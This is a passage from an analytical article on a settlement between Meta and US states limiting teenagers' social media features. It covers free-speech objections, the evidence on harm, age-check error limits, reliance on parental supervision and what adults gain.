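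Like counts are Kosseff's clearest example. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, temporarily blocked the part of a California law that would have hidden them from minors, because the state had less restrictive ways to protect mental health. The weak results of Instagram's own trial make the restriction even harder to justify. But in the same ruling the court declined to block most of the law's limits on personalised feeds for children, so states may have more power over ranking than the settlement suggests.

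In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to include in a feed, but it expressly left open whether that protection covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A feed that ranks purely by predicted engagement comes close to that description. If courts decide that such a ranking does not express the company's opinion, legislators could regulate it more easily than they can regulate the removal of posts.

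The objection about speech is strongest against the settlement's content rules. Meta must limit teenagers' exposure to material that is inappropriate under its own rules, and states can take it to court if they think it has failed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that an attorney general could use this power to push Meta into hiding information about sexuality or reproductive health (EFF, 2026). Muting notifications during lessons carries much less of that risk.

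Meta can give up its own rights in a settlement, but teenagers who lose access to information had no say in it. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it isn't clear whether users have any legal way to challenge the terms.

### Which features cause the harm?

Nobody has shown how much each restricted feature contributes to poor mental health. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence will look weaker for each feature tested alone, because the combination is what matters. She may be right, but this makes the claim harder to refute and gives courts little help in deciding what to restrict.

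The settlement could produce better evidence. Because Florida stayed out, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep and mood there with changes in neighbouring states after the limits begin. The comparison would be imperfect because Florida has its own law restricting younger teenagers' accounts, and because all the limits would be tested together. Meta could learn more by introducing the terms in a random order within each state, perhaps starting with the night block for some teenagers and hidden like counts for others. The states could have required this but apparently did not.

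### Age checks

Meta must assess the age of every user in the participating states within a year so that it can identify and protect teenagers. Anyone who opens a new account will get a teenager's account if Meta has not assessed their age after 14 days, whatever age they gave.

The settlement limits how often the checks may mistake a minor for an adult. For methods that Meta buys from other companies, the limit after one year is 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Meta's own methods can be less accurate at first. These limits don't count people who deliberately cheat, so the share of teenagers who escape the restrictions could be much higher.

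The settlement does not limit how many adults Meta may wrongly classify as minors. If Meta misclassified 2% of 200 million adults, 4 million people would have to appeal or accept a teenager's account. EFF also objects that the age checks threaten anonymity and that Meta must monitor adult accounts for signs that their owners are younger than they claimed. The settlement requires Meta to delete most data it collects solely to check someone's age, but sets no firm deadline.

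### Reliance on parents

To loosen a teenager's limits, a parent has to link their account to the child's. The parent can then see how long the child spends on the apps and the usernames of the people the child messages and connects with. According to EFF, the parent can't see the contents of the messages. This may suit many families, but it could be dangerous for a gay teenager with hostile parents.

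Few families have used such tools so far. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites internal Meta data in which less than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should design safe products instead of relying on parents to police their children.

Low enrolment makes the deal's time limits stricter in practice, because they stay on unless a parent intervenes, but it weakens the feed and autoplay options, because most of the parents who could insist on them won't be enrolled. More parents may enrol now that their children have a reason to ask them to, but many of those children will be asking for more time.

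### What adults get

Adults gain almost nothing from the American measures. EFF notes that the settlement gives over-18s no new privacy protections or controls, though they must also go through the age checks. The evidence on wellbeing doesn't justify excluding adults entirely, since people over 35 seemed to benefit more than younger people from leaving Facebook. The Commission's demands would help adults more, because phasing out infinite scroll and changing the recommender system would alter TikTok for everyone.

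Governments have good reasons not to impose limits such as bedtimes on adults, but they could require companies to offer adults the same limits as an option. This would need no age check and would leave the decision with the user. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most adults given such a tool chose to restrict themselves.
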